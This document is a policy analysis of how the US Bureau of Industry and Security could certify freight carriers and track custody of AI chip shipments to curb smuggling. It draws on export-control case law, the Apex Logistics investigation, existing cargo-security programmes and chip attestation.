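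The court gave three main reasons. First, the act requires a guilty state of mind for criminal penalties and for some civil violations, but not for this one. Second, the court had accepted in 1993 that BIS could penalise a company for unknowingly "causing" a violation, a word that appears in the same sentence of the regulation. Third, judges defer to the government on national security. The court added that BIS considers culpability when it sets the penalty, so an isolated mistake may bring only a warning letter or no action.

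The D.C. Circuit ruled only that BIS's interpretation of the act wasn't blatantly wrong, which leaves open whether it is right. Congress has exempted BIS's export control functions from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. FedEx therefore had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, a type of challenge the court called "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Offering a better reading of the act would not have been enough.

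A year later the Supreme Court held in a case about Twitter that aiding and abetting normally requires conscious participation in the wrongdoing. The D.C. Circuit applied this in *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024). It threw out a $1 million fine that the department had imposed on Amazon because foreign sellers shipped illegal meat, poultry and plant products to its warehouses. The court found that Amazon had merely provided a neutral service. It distinguished the FedEx case, which came before the Twitter decision, required the challenger to meet a much harder test, and concerned national security. The FedEx ruling therefore stands, but BIS would be unwise to base a new scheme on its most contested part.

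BIS could largely avoid the problem by giving carriers duties of their own. In the Amazon case, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that an agency may be able to hold direct violators strictly liable, including those who carry forbidden goods into the country. A carrier that accepted controlled chips without a certificate, or failed to file a discrepancy report, would be breaking the rule itself, so BIS wouldn't need to show that the carrier had helped someone else break one.

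Strict liability could also discourage useful reports. A carrier that tells BIS it delivered servers to a suspicious warehouse may be providing evidence of its own violation. But the 2018 act lets the Commerce Department decide how much culpability matters when it sets civil penalties. BIS could probably promise by regulation to waive or reduce penalties for certified carriers that report promptly, much as McGlinchey proposed for suspicious activity reports.

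### How US law reaches servers built abroad

When a factory in Taiwan assembles servers and sends them directly to a data centre in Malaysia, nobody files a declaration in the Automated Export System, because nothing leaves the United States. BIS's guidance defines a freight forwarder as a person in the United States, so a Taiwanese forwarder doesn't have the filing duties of an American one.

US law can still apply to the servers. The 2018 act covers reexports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. BIS also uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to certain items that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. According to another law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept this rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it revised its controls in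 November 2026. The Taiwanese factory can therefore need an American licence for a shipment that never passes through the United States.

BIS's main difficulty is finding out about a shipment and influencing the people who handle it. It learns of a shipment in advance if someone applies for a licence, but a smuggler may not apply. BIS has the most leverage over NVIDIA and the American server builders, which have staff and assets in the United States and need its permission to export. It could make them require certified transport in their contracts with assemblers and distributors. The obligation would then pass down the supply chain with the goods, but the American company would have to find out when a distributor ignored it.

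BIS can add a foreign carrier to the Entity List or deny it the right to take part in American exports. An international airline would take this very seriously because it needs American aircraft parts, but a small trucking company that carries servers from Singapore to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor may not care. These powers therefore have the least effect on the small carriers that worry Harithas most.

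### The two closest precedents

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires exporters to have an independent company examine chips before they leave, under its January 2026 rule on sales to China. Applications for H200-class chips qualify for case-by-case review only if a laboratory will confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have the necessary expertise. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China may control it, and it may have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory, names it to BIS, and submits its certificate.

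BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", including by letter to an exporter. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another qualified laboratory.

The laboratory rule would be a good start on a certification scheme if it were adapted to carriers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't need to regulate the laboratories directly, because it made their use a condition of favourable treatment for the exporter. The exporter makes the initial choice of laboratory, which saves BIS staff time but means that BIS may discover an unsuitable one late. BIS uses a more formal procedure for chip designers and packaging companies, which apply to a government committee to join an approved list. That procedure would suit carriers better if BIS wants to examine them before they handle any shipments. BIS would also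 have to relax the headquarters requirement, since a scheme limited to American carriers would exclude many of the companies that move servers around Asia.

The laboratory's job is also easier to supervise, because it tests a sample of chips in one place and finishes before the shipment leaves. Its certificate shows what the chips can do, but not where they go afterwards.

The January rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported to China from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send the same chips from another country, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify for the more favourable policy. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the chip would presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff. This detour guarantees an American export filing and a chance for an American inspection. But it would be a strange way to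 protect ordinary shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia, since it would lengthen the journey and add handovers at which someone could divert the chips. BIS expected the January rule to generate only about 100 more licence applications a year.

The rule in force since November 19, 2026 is more directly useful. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting.

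This creates licences to which BIS could attach a carrier condition. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. In the earlier example, the Californian builder would need a licence to send its fifty servers to Singapore, and moving them on to Malaysia would also need authorisation. BIS could specify certified carriers for both journeys and ask for proof that the servers had reached the data centre. That would settle whether the scheme stops at the first delivery, which Harithas left open. A dishonest reseller could still send the servers elsewhere without applying for authorisation, but the missing proof of delivery would give BIS a reason to look for them.

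The exemption would free many shipments to the American hyperscalers from the condition. The shipments still covered include sales to local cloud companies and resellers, which resemble the buyers in most known smuggling cases, so the condition would apply roughly where the risk is greatest. Smugglers might respond by setting up front companies with American headquarters. BIS would then need to check the reports from exempt transactions as carefully as it checks licence applications.

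The other main part of the rule concerns data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies when a data centre changes its use after delivery, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, without the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content. A carrier scheme could use the same approach to require certified transport when a second owner moves the chips.

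### Regulation, licence, exemption or statute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could impose the carrier requirement through a general regulation. It says the 2018 act authorises it to require licences and take "any other action necessary to carry out" the act, provided that no other law prohibits it. A rule on who may transport controlled chips seems to fall within this power, though no court has ruled on this. BIS could issue the rule without inviting comments first, and a carrier that challenged it would probably face the same difficult test that FedEx did.

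BIS would still have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under the Act, the government can't penalise anyone for failing to provide information unless the collection has a valid approval number from the White House budget office, so BIS would need one before it could punish a carrier for a missing discrepancy report. It would also need a transitional arrangement for shipments already on the way, like the conditional 30-day allowance in the November rule that Morrison Foerster describes.

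A regulation could cover every shipment of controlled chips, but a later decision could remove it just as easily. BIS abandoned its January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule, within four months and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS has also changed its position on what export controls cover. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agency had maintained since 2009 that the controls didn't cover the supply of computing power over the internet, a position the November rule narrows considerably.

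BIS does not always make the decision, either. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the government issued the rule as President Trump left for a trip to China, while the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. A carrier that spends money on certification will want some assurance that the government won't drop the requirement after the next summit.

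Licence conditions would be quicker and easier to adjust. Breaching a licence already violates the 2018 act, and forwarders in the United States already have to make sure that transport is consistent with it. BIS could begin with a few licences for Malaysia, see whether carriers can meet the conditions, and then extend them to other countries. But the conditions would cover only licensed shipments. A front company that hides its Chinese owners and operates in a country with no general licence requirement would escape them.

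A third possibility is to exempt companies that use certified carriers from individual licensing. BIS did something similar for foreign data centres in 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the programme let American companies export chips to data centres that BIS had approved in advance, without applying for a separate licence each time. The data centre's host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be secure.

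Companies might welcome certified transport if it saved them months of waiting for licences. But the offer would attract mainly honest companies, since a smuggler would rather avoid the extra records. It would work better alongside a licence requirement that already covers everyone else. BIS could, for instance, make certified transport a condition of the November rule's exemption for American companies. This would extend custody records to the hyperscalers' shipments, where the risk is lower but the volume is large.

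Congress could create the scheme by statute. That would take longer, but a new administration couldn't end it on its own. Congress could also fund staff, protect carriers that report suspicious shipments, and specify whether a carrier must know about a violation before BIS can fine it. The Chip Security Act is the obvious place for these provisions, though it deals mainly with what happens to chips after delivery.

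Conditions on licences for the five countries look like the best choice for a first version. They need no new legal theory, and BIS could drop or revise them if they failed. The public can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so carriers and exporters have an early chance to say what conditions they could meet.

### What foreign customs services would have to do

To sign Harithas's digital waybills, customs officers along the route would need access to the system and a way to check that the carrier was on the American list. If something looked wrong, they would have to hold the cargo and tell BIS what they knew. No American regulation can require them to do any of this. A Malaysian officer also needs grounds in Malaysian law to hold a server that is legal to own in Malaysia.

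Local export permits can supply those grounds. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of companies under tighter control. Officers in both places therefore have a local document to look for, and the waybill could include the permit number.

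Singapore also controls strategic goods, but its government has said it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. They could bring the case because lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore, whatever American export rules require. Custody records might help in such cases by showing that servers left for another country soon after the buyer had promised to keep them.

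These governments also have different aims from the United States, which wants to limit China's computing power. Singapore and Malaysia want busy ports and investment in data centres, and both trade heavily with China. Inspecting server crates brings in no extra duty, and shippers who find the checks too slow can use another port. Taiwan has its own security reasons for keeping advanced chips from China, so its interests are probably closer to Washington's, but its manufacturers also need to ship many servers quickly.

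In the November rule, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore responded by reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Such threats give governments a reason to stop smuggling, but also a reason not to publicise it, since a country that finds many smuggled servers may appear to have tolerated them. BIS could reduce this risk by stating that it will count seizures and prosecutions in a country's favour.

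The scheme would be more robust if it didn't depend on foreign officers' signatures. Carriers already receive permits, declarations and clearance notices from customs authorities, and BIS could require carriers to attach copies to the waybill. Copies could be forged, so customs services would ideally confirm a sample. That is much less to ask of Malaysia or Singapore than joining an American tracking system, and if either refused, the carrier would still have a record of who held the chips.

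## Deciding which logistics providers to certify

If BIS makes certified transport a condition of its licences, it will have to decide which carriers to certify. Harithas proposes eight criteria, a workshop and a test. These would be reasonably good at identifying carriers that are competent, solvent and hard to rob, but much less useful for identifying carriers whose staff turn away dishonest customers. Several of the forwarders that the US government has punished broke the rules because an owner or manager chose to.

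Apex Logistics, a large freight forwarder currently under US investigation, is a useful test case for certification because it would have been a strong applicant on paper.

### The Apex Logistics investigation

Apex began in Shanghai in 2001 and is now based in Singapore. *S'pore-based Apex Logistics 'fully cooperating' in US probe into alleged smuggling* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Swiss logistics group Kuehne+Nagel bought a majority stake in Apex in May 2021 and the rest in October 2025. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported on August 27, 2026, that the US government was investigating whether Apex had helped move NVIDIA servers to China. The case could lead to the first action against a transport company over smuggled chips.

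Investigators are looking at 47 shipments from 2024, according to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai news site that summarised the Bloomberg story. The number of servers in each shipment is unclear. The suspected route ran from Taiwan to the United States, then to another Asian country, then to Hong Kong, where trucks picked up the servers to take them to mainland China. Some of the goods reportedly carried a shipping code indicating that US export controls didn't apply to them. The report links this code to two employees who left Apex after BIS began its investigation.

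All of this is alleged, and by the end of November 2026 no charge, penalty or finding against Apex or the two former employees had been made public. Apex told Bloomberg that it knew of American interest in "a small number of shipments" from 2024 that may have included equipment later forwarded to prohibited places. It said it was cooperating fully and committed to compliance. Kuehne+Nagel told Liang that this was an isolated matter unrelated to the parent company, which the authorities had not contacted. NVIDIA and Supermicro, which assembled the servers, are not accused in the case.

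It is also unknown whether anyone at Apex realised the code was wrong, if it was. An employee could have chosen it to disguise the servers, picked it by mistake, or copied it from a customer's paperwork. Bloomberg's sources said Apex worked for the companies that bought the servers and had no direct business relationship with Supermicro. If a buyer was a front, Apex may therefore have relied on that buyer's description of the goods.

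### What the eight criteria would show

Harithas's full CSIS proposal, *Chip Export Control* (2024), describes each criterion in a sentence or less, so BIS would have to work out what evidence to ask for.

His first criterion is a five-year record of major incidents, policy breaches and violations. An assessor could get records of penalties and warning letters from BIS and customs authorities, and ask the carrier for its internal incident log. But a clean record may just mean that nobody has caught the carrier. The Apex shipments took place in 2024 and the investigation became public in August 2026, so an assessor working in 2025 would probably have found nothing.

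Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 forwarders have knowingly carried diverted chips and investigators have caught a quarter of them, roughly the share of smuggling that Epoch AI assumes is detected. Excluding those forwarders would only reduce the share of bad forwarders from 5 percent to about 3.8 percent. Five years is also a short period to review for a large carrier. FedEx paid penalties to BIS in 2011 and 2017, so a five-year review at the time of the second penalty could have missed the first.

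For screening technology, the assessor would want equipment lists, maintenance records and perhaps a demonstration. X-ray machines in cargo warehouses are mainly used to find explosives. They can confirm that a box contains electronics, but not whether a server needs an export licence. A cheap barcode scanner would help more if the carrier could compare the serial number on the box with the server builder's records.

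Background checks would provide criminal records, employment histories and proof of identity. They are worth doing, but they can't identify someone who hasn't broken the law yet. Harithas proposes checking staff involved in shipping controlled items, which could leave out senior people who never touch a shipment. Richard Shih, the founder and former chief executive of a California freight forwarder, admitted conspiring to ship goods to Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of U.S. Freight Forwarding Company Pleads Guilty*. BIS should check owners and executives as well.

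Harithas includes financial audits because he thinks financially sound companies are less prone to corruption. That may be true of companies, but an employee's temptations depend on their own finances. FreightWaves' *Freight forwarding manager sentenced for violating U.S. export controls* describes a regional manager at Delex Air Cargo who used false documents and intermediary countries to get goods to Russia. She received 18 months in prison and forfeited $77,000, a sum that would be hard to notice in a large forwarder's accounts. Apex would have passed the financial test easily. According to Marktpuls' *Cost-reduction measures at Kuehne+Nagel to mitigate challenging market environment* (2025), its parent expected to pay 886 million Swiss francs for the last 24.9 percent of Apex, which implies a total value of about 3.6 billion francs.

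To judge a carrier's documentation, an assessor could sample its shipping files and check how often it files export declarations late or has to correct them. This would find careless carriers, but it could miss false declarations, which can be complete and on time, as smugglers have good reason to make them. To detect these, the assessor would need evidence from outside the carrier, such as the builder's invoice. DLA Piper (2025) discusses a BIS settlement with the freight company Eleview and two individuals as an example of how inaccurate documents and shipments through third countries create risks for transport companies.

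The route criterion favours direct journeys, but one leg of an indirect route can look direct. In the Apex case, investigators suspect that servers went from Taiwan to Southeast Asia via the United States, crossing the Pacific twice. The investigation concentrates on the journey from the United States to Southeast Asia, and a forwarder hired only for that leg might see an ordinary direct flight. The named destination may also reveal little. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), prosecutors reviewed the records of a Californian company whose owners are accused of sending AI chips to China, and found at least 20 shipments to shipping and forwarding companies. An assessor should therefore ask where the cargo came from and who will collect it from the forwarder at the other end.

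Harithas's last criterion is an "established rapport" with customs and enforcement agencies in the region. References from those agencies could be unreliable, because he also rates bribery of customs officials as highly likely to escape detection, and a bribed official would presumably recommend the carrier. An assessor would do better to measure how quickly the carrier answers requests for documents and how many suspicious shipments it has stopped, for example.

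The remaining criterion, staff training, overlaps with his workshop. Apex could probably have met that one too, since Armstrong (2019), in *Apex Logistics International Builds Out its West Coast Perishables Operations*, lists courses on trade compliance among the services it sold. In 2019, five years before the shipments in question, Apex had 2,500 employees, $1.35 billion in revenue and three US warehouses that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had certified to screen air cargo. It also belonged to the US customs agency's trusted-trader programme and held a certification from an industry association that combats cargo theft. Unisco's directory entry, *Apex Logistics International Inc*, also lists the customs membership, but it is undated and so is weak evidence that Apex was still a member in 2024.

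The criteria would therefore probably not have excluded Apex, unless an assessor had found something that isn't public. The result would be the same whether or not the allegations are correct, which is a weakness in the criteria.

Harithas also leaves out ownership. Requiring a five-year record keeps new carriers out, but a smuggler with enough money could buy an established one, just as smugglers buy shelf companies for their age. BIS already checks chip-testing laboratories for Chinese control and a financial interest in the sale. Carriers should at least have to disclose their owners, report any change of control, and declare any financial links with the buyers whose chips they carry. Excluding every carrier with a Chinese parent would be easier to justify than excluding every carrier with business in China, which would remove much of the Asian airfreight industry.

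### The workshop and the test

Harithas expects the workshop and test to cost little beyond the logistics, and proposes providing recordings for people who can't attend. The workshop could be quite useful for a small forwarder that has never handled an AI server.

Teaching carriers the export rules would do nothing about one that already knows them. The Loadstar reports that the Florida forwarder Access USA Shipping admitted about 150 export violations and agreed to a $27 million penalty. Its staff had described weapons parts as "fishing tools and spare parts" and "toy accessories". Officials from BIS and other agencies had visited the company several times, and a BIS agent once spent two hours explaining the regulations to an employee. The violations continued despite these visits and an email in which the chief technology officer told the owner that the company was breaking the law on purpose.

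BIS would need to decide which of a company's employees take the certification test. If a forwarder with thousands of employees sends only its compliance director, BIS will learn little about the clerk who fills in export declarations at one of its airport offices. Everyone who can enter or change the classification, consignee or destination of a controlled shipment should take the test, along with their managers. Remote candidates would need to prove their identity.

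Multiple-choice questions also don't resemble the job closely. The assessor could instead give each clerk twenty shipping files, a few of them with a wrong classification or an implausible buyer, and see which shipments the clerk stops. After certification, BIS could occasionally place test orders through ordinary sales staff, without warning the carrier, to check whether employees still refuse a suspicious order when a customer is waiting and refusal may cost them a commission.

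The annual refresher that Harithas proposes would keep staff informed about new rules, which matters because BIS has changed them often since 2022. But attending the refresher shouldn't be enough to renew a carrier's certificate. The carrier should also have to submit an updated list of its owners, sites and authorised staff, and account for any shipments that went wrong during the year.

### What existing programmes require

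Governments and industry already certify logistics companies for other purposes. US Customs and Border Protection runs the voluntary Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT). The World Customs Organization has a similar international standard for Authorized Economic Operators (AEOs), and national customs services apply it in their own ways. The TSA's Certified Cargo Screening Program lets approved warehouses screen freight bound for passenger aircraft. The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA) sets security standards for companies that store or carry goods attractive to thieves.

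| Programme | What it certifies | Who checks | Length of approval | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TPAT | A company | US customs specialists | Revalidation at least every four years | Tampering with cargo, especially by terrorists |
| AEO | A company | National customs services | Varies by country | Insecure cargo and breaches of customs rules |
| Certified Cargo Screening Program | A single facility | TSA | Three years | Explosives on aircraft |
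| TAPA | Warehouses or trucking operations | Mostly independent auditors | Three years, with self-audits in between | Theft |

APL Logistics' *CTPAT A Smoother More Secure Supply Chain* (2021) gives one member's account of what C-TPAT involves. The company assesses the risks at its facilities, fixes any gaps, keeps written procedures for inspecting containers and seals, and reports security breaches. These duties make it harder to break into a container, but they don't establish whether the goods inside need an export licence.

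The AEO standard comes closest to Harithas's list. BSI, which sells certification services, summarises the usual requirements as a history of compliance with customs rules, good internal security, solvency and ethical conduct. The full standard also covers record-keeping, staff training, business partners and recovery from incidents. Each country runs its own programme, so the quality of the checks varies. The United States already recognises the programmes of several partners, including Singapore and Taiwan.

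The cargo screening programme is the most useful model for chain of custody. A certified facility must protect freight from the time it is screened until it reaches the airline or another approved company. If someone breaks that chain, the freight must be screened again. TSA also vets the facility's staff and requires a named security coordinator. But the custody duty often lasts only hours and ends before the aircraft takes off. A facility can also meet every requirement and still send an AI server to a smuggler, as long as the server poses no danger to the aircraft.

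TAPA's standards are more detailed about theft. They cover alarms, cameras, warehouse access, and the locks and tracking devices on trucks, which makes them suitable for a pallet of servers worth several million dollars. But they are written on the assumption that the customer wants the cargo to reach the stated destination, and in a smuggling scheme the customer may be planning to divert it.

BIS could accept these certificates as evidence of physical security. Many carriers already hold several, and inspecting the same locks and cameras again would waste time. BIS could then use its few assessors to examine what the other programmes largely leave out, mainly how the carrier classifies goods, who its customers are, and who can change the paperwork.

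There is little evidence on whether certification makes carriers more honest. No known published study compares how often certified and uncertified forwarders break export rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2017 that because of data problems, C-TPAT's managers could not even tell whether members were getting the promised benefits, such as fewer inspections.

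Simply comparing the violation rates of members and non-members would be misleading anyway. Careful companies are more likely to apply, so members might have fewer violations even if the programme had no effect. Customs officers also inspect members less often, so they find fewer of the violations that do occur. BIS could get better evidence by randomly selecting shipments from certified and uncertified carriers and checking them equally thoroughly. This would be easiest at the start, before every carrier of AI chips had to be certified.

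### Company, site, route or staff

A company-wide certificate would be the simplest to administer, but it could cover very different operations. Apex's San Francisco warehouse exported cherries and seafood, and a good inspection there would be little evidence of how well an office in another country handles bookings for server shipments. If Kuehne+Nagel had held a group-wide certificate, BIS would also have hesitated to revoke it over one subsidiary, because that would have disrupted a large amount of honest trade.

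Certifying each site would let BIS suspend one office without stopping the others, and would show which sites had been inspected. But forwarders often arrange shipments far from the cargo, so the office where staff enter the export classification needs a certificate as much as the warehouse does. Small subcontractors can also leave a gap. If a certified forwarder hires an uncertified trucking company for the last fifty kilometres, the servers travel the riskiest part of the journey outside the scheme.

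Approving routes permanently makes less sense, because flights and airports change. It would be more practical to approve the planned route with each licence and let the carrier choose from a short list of alternatives if a flight is cancelled. The carrier would report the change within, say, a day and explain any stop that wasn't on the list.

Certifying individual staff would reach the people who make the decisions. It would also stop someone dismissed by one carrier from quietly doing the same job at another. But making individuals the only certificate holders would let a company blame its clerks for practices that its managers encouraged. BIS would also have to process new certifications as staff came and went.

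The best arrangement is probably a certificate for each legal entity, listing its approved sites and the staff authorised to handle controlled shipments. The entity would remain responsible for all of them. BIS could remove a person or a site without revoking the certificate. Each licence would specify the route.

### Audits and revocation

Harithas offers green-lane treatment to carriers that submit to BIS audits after the first year, which seems to make those audits optional. His revocation clause covers sellers but not carriers. Both gaps would need to be closed, because if BIS couldn't audit carriers or revoke their certificates, certification would mainly help carriers advertise.

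Auditors should pick actual shipments and follow them through a carrier's records, as well as read its policies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.6 Million Penalty for Sanctions Violations* describes a US forwarder whose own procedures required sanctions screening and legal review. The forwarder skipped both and hired a blocked Venezuelan state airline, which used an Iranian-operated aircraft. That was a Treasury Department case, but BIS auditors would face the same problem.

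Which shipments an auditor checks matters a great deal. Suppose a forwarder handles 10,000 exports in a year and 47 of them carry a false code. An auditor who checks 100 exports at random has about a 38 percent chance of picking at least one of the 47. If all 47 are among the forwarder's 500 shipments of AI servers, checking 30 of those 500 at random raises the chance to about 95 percent.

But the auditor can't find those 500 by searching the forwarder's records for controlled goods, because the search would miss the shipments with the false code, which are the ones that matter. BIS would need to get the list from the server builders, with the serial number of each server they released and the name of the carrier that picked it up.

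An audit also has to have consequences. BIS settled with USGoBuy, a package forwarder in Portland, Oregon, in June 2021 and suspended part of its penalty, then activated that part in June 2024 because of repeated violations, as Melendez recounts. In what appears to be the same case, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forwarder Hit with Export Denial for Repeated Violations* reports that an audit required by the settlement found "significant continued deficiencies" and apparent new violations. The forwarder didn't fix the problems, so BIS barred it from taking part in American exports. The audit found the violations, but three years would be a long time for a carrier of AI chips to stay in business after a first offence.

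Suspending a certificate could be much faster than imposing a penalty, because BIS would be withdrawing a permission it had granted. BIS can already drop a chip-testing laboratory at will. The same power over carriers would be unfair to those that had invested in certification, and might discourage good ones from applying. C-TPAT gives members a right to appeal suspension or expulsion, and certified carriers should have one too. A suspended carrier would also need instructions for cargo already in the air.

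The Apex investigation shows why BIS needs something between full approval and revocation. If BIS suspended carriers whenever it began an investigation, it would punish some innocent companies and alert guilty employees, who could then destroy evidence. If it waited for a final finding, suspect shipments could continue for years. While an investigation was secret, BIS could have more of the carrier's shipments inspected. Once it was no longer secret, BIS could require the carrier to get BIS approval before releasing any controlled shipment.

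BIS should also give carriers a reason to report problems. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a forwarder that helped export servers and network switches to Iran without authorisation. The forwarder assisted BIS with the investigation, which led to two seizures, and later helped with another case. BIS imposed no fine and suspended a two-year export ban, which it would waive if the forwarder committed no more violations. It also ordered training for the responsible staff. A certified carrier that discovers a false classification by one of its employees should expect similar leniency if it reports the problem at once, but should expect to lose its certificate if it hides the problem.

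### Controls on staff and classification

The alleged code in the Apex case points to a weakness in the whole scheme. Only controlled chips require a certified carrier, so someone could take an AI server out of the scheme with a single false entry at the start that records it as an uncontrolled product. The shipment would then need no certified carrier or digital waybill, and its disappearance would produce no discrepancy report.

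The public accounts don't identify the code. Goods leaving the United States are nearly always subject to the export regulations, even when they need no licence, so software could reject any entry that lists a server as not subject to them. A false code meaning that no licence was required would be harder to catch. In 2024 many shipments of AI servers to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence if the buyer wasn't Chinese-owned. If the servers were going to either country, a false code might have served mainly to avoid attention.

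According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), prosecutors accuse two men, Gong and Yuan, of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and others. The network allegedly put a nonexistent brand on NVIDIA chips and classified them as generic computer parts. A carrier's staff could be deceived by such labels or help produce them.

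The most useful control would be to have the server builder classify the product instead of the carrier. The builder knows what it has made, so it could enter the classification and serial numbers in the waybill before releasing the goods. The forwarder could read this entry but not change it. In a case like the one alleged against Apex, where the builder had no direct dealings with the forwarder, this would give the forwarder a description that didn't come from the buyer. If the export declaration then didn't match the waybill, the system could hold the shipment until BIS or the builder had resolved the difference.

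Two people from different teams should have to approve any correction to a classification, and at least one of them should have no sales target. The system would record their names, the time and the reason. Banks use similar rules for large payments because two employees are harder to bribe or deceive than one. This rule wouldn't stop managers who direct both employees to cooperate, so the builder should also get an automatic notice of each change.

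Carriers should also rotate the staff who handle a single customer's controlled shipments, and tell BIS when an authorised employee leaves. The two former Apex employees reportedly left after BIS started investigating. Their departure is not evidence of guilt, but BIS would want to know where to find them, and another certified carrier should know about an unresolved investigation before giving them the same access.

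These controls would have made it harder for an Apex employee acting alone to apply a false code, if that is what happened. They would have done much less if the servers were correctly classified when they left the United States and the buyer then sent them to Hong Kong with a different carrier. They also depend on the builder's entry staying attached to the same servers at every handover and whenever someone opens the crates, splits the shipment or moves the goods to another warehouse.

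## Recording custody from factory to delivery

People at the destination can use the server builder's entry only if they can tell which servers it describes. Each chip, server and crate therefore needs an identifier, and someone has to check the identifiers whenever the cargo changes hands. Harithas sketches such a record in his account of the digital waybill but leaves out much of the detail, including who confirms delivery.

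In a hypothetical shipment, a factory in Taiwan sends 64 servers to a data centre in Malaysia. Each server travels in its own crate and holds eight chips, for a total of 512. Four servers, with 32 chips, never arrive. At roughly $40,000 each, the price CSIS gives for an H100, the missing chips alone would be worth about $1.3 million.

### Identifying chips and servers

NVIDIA's chips already have serial numbers. A guide from NVIDIA (2023) shows where to find the number on a printed label, next to a barcode. An operator can also read the number from a running server, using NVIDIA's software or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing the server remotely. Some servers lack this controller, and some controllers can't list the chips' serial numbers.

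The factory would scan the chips' labels as it installs them, then compare the labels with the numbers it reads electronically during the final test. It would record which eight chips are in each server, which crate holds the server, and which consignment includes the crate. In the example, one waybill would cover 512 chip numbers, 64 server numbers and 64 crate numbers.

The links can be followed in both directions. If crate 17 disappears, BIS can look up which eight chips were in it. If investigators later find one of those chips in Shenzhen, they can trace it back to the crate and to the last company that signed for it.

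Harithas's waybill leaves out individual chips, so it would show that four servers were missing but not which 32 chips to look for. His privacy objection to a chip registry is based on the example of Intel's processors for home computers, whereas AI servers mostly belong to companies. NVIDIA's chips already have serial numbers, so copying those numbers into a shipping record would not require any change to the chips.

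The links can go out of date if a technician replaces a faulty chip and doesn't update the record. A later check will then find a mismatch that looks like smuggling. The record should also state what kind of part each serial number belongs to. In NVIDIA's sample output, a chip and the circuit board that holds such chips have the same serial number, though this is probably a placeholder.

Labels are easy to copy, and smugglers have reportedly copied serial numbers onto other servers before inspections, according to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*. A cryptographic key inside the chip is much harder to copy. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that NVIDIA burns a unique private key, a secret number, into every H100 during production and certifies the matching public key.

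To check a chip, a process called attestation, a computer sends it a random number. The chip signs its answer with the private key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. A recorded answer won't work, because the random number is different each time. Intel offers a service that can check up to eight NVIDIA chips in one request, so each server in the example would need only one request.

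Attestation proves that a particular genuine chip answered, but not where it was, because a server in another country could answer over the internet. It also requires power, so nobody can use it while the servers are in crates, and the strongest checks are available only at the factory and the data centre. The H100 was the first AI chip with comprehensive attestation features, so for older chips such as the A100 the record would have to rely on serial numbers.

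### The waybill and its signatures

Harithas's waybill would list the goods and their quantity, value and origin, as well as the carrier and destination. It would also carry a QR code or similar tag.

To trace the four missing servers, the waybill would also need the list of linked serial numbers, the seal numbers, the planned route and a delivery deadline. It should include the licence or permit number, and name the consignee and the end user separately. It also needs signature spaces for each company that takes over the cargo and for the recipient. Harithas provides signature spaces only for customs officers.

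He describes the QR code as tamper-proof, but anyone can photograph one and print a copy that links to the same genuine waybill. The system could catch some copies by looking for impossible journeys, such as a crate scanned in Penang and then in Johor ten minutes later. Otherwise, digital signatures have to provide the protection against forgery.

When the builder completes its entry, its software calculates a hash of the entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one digit of the entry changes. The software then signs the hash with the builder's private key, and anyone with the builder's public key can check that the signature matches the entry. If a forwarder's clerk changes "64 servers" to "60 servers", the check fails.

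Each later entry would include the previous entry's hash. If *e₅* is the fifth entry and *h₄* is the hash of the fourth, then the fifth hash is *h₅* = *H*(*e₅*, *h₄*), where *H* is the formula that produces hashes. Anyone who altered the second entry would change its hash, which would no longer match the one recorded in the third. Someone could still remove the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid, so the builder or BIS should keep a copy of the latest hash.

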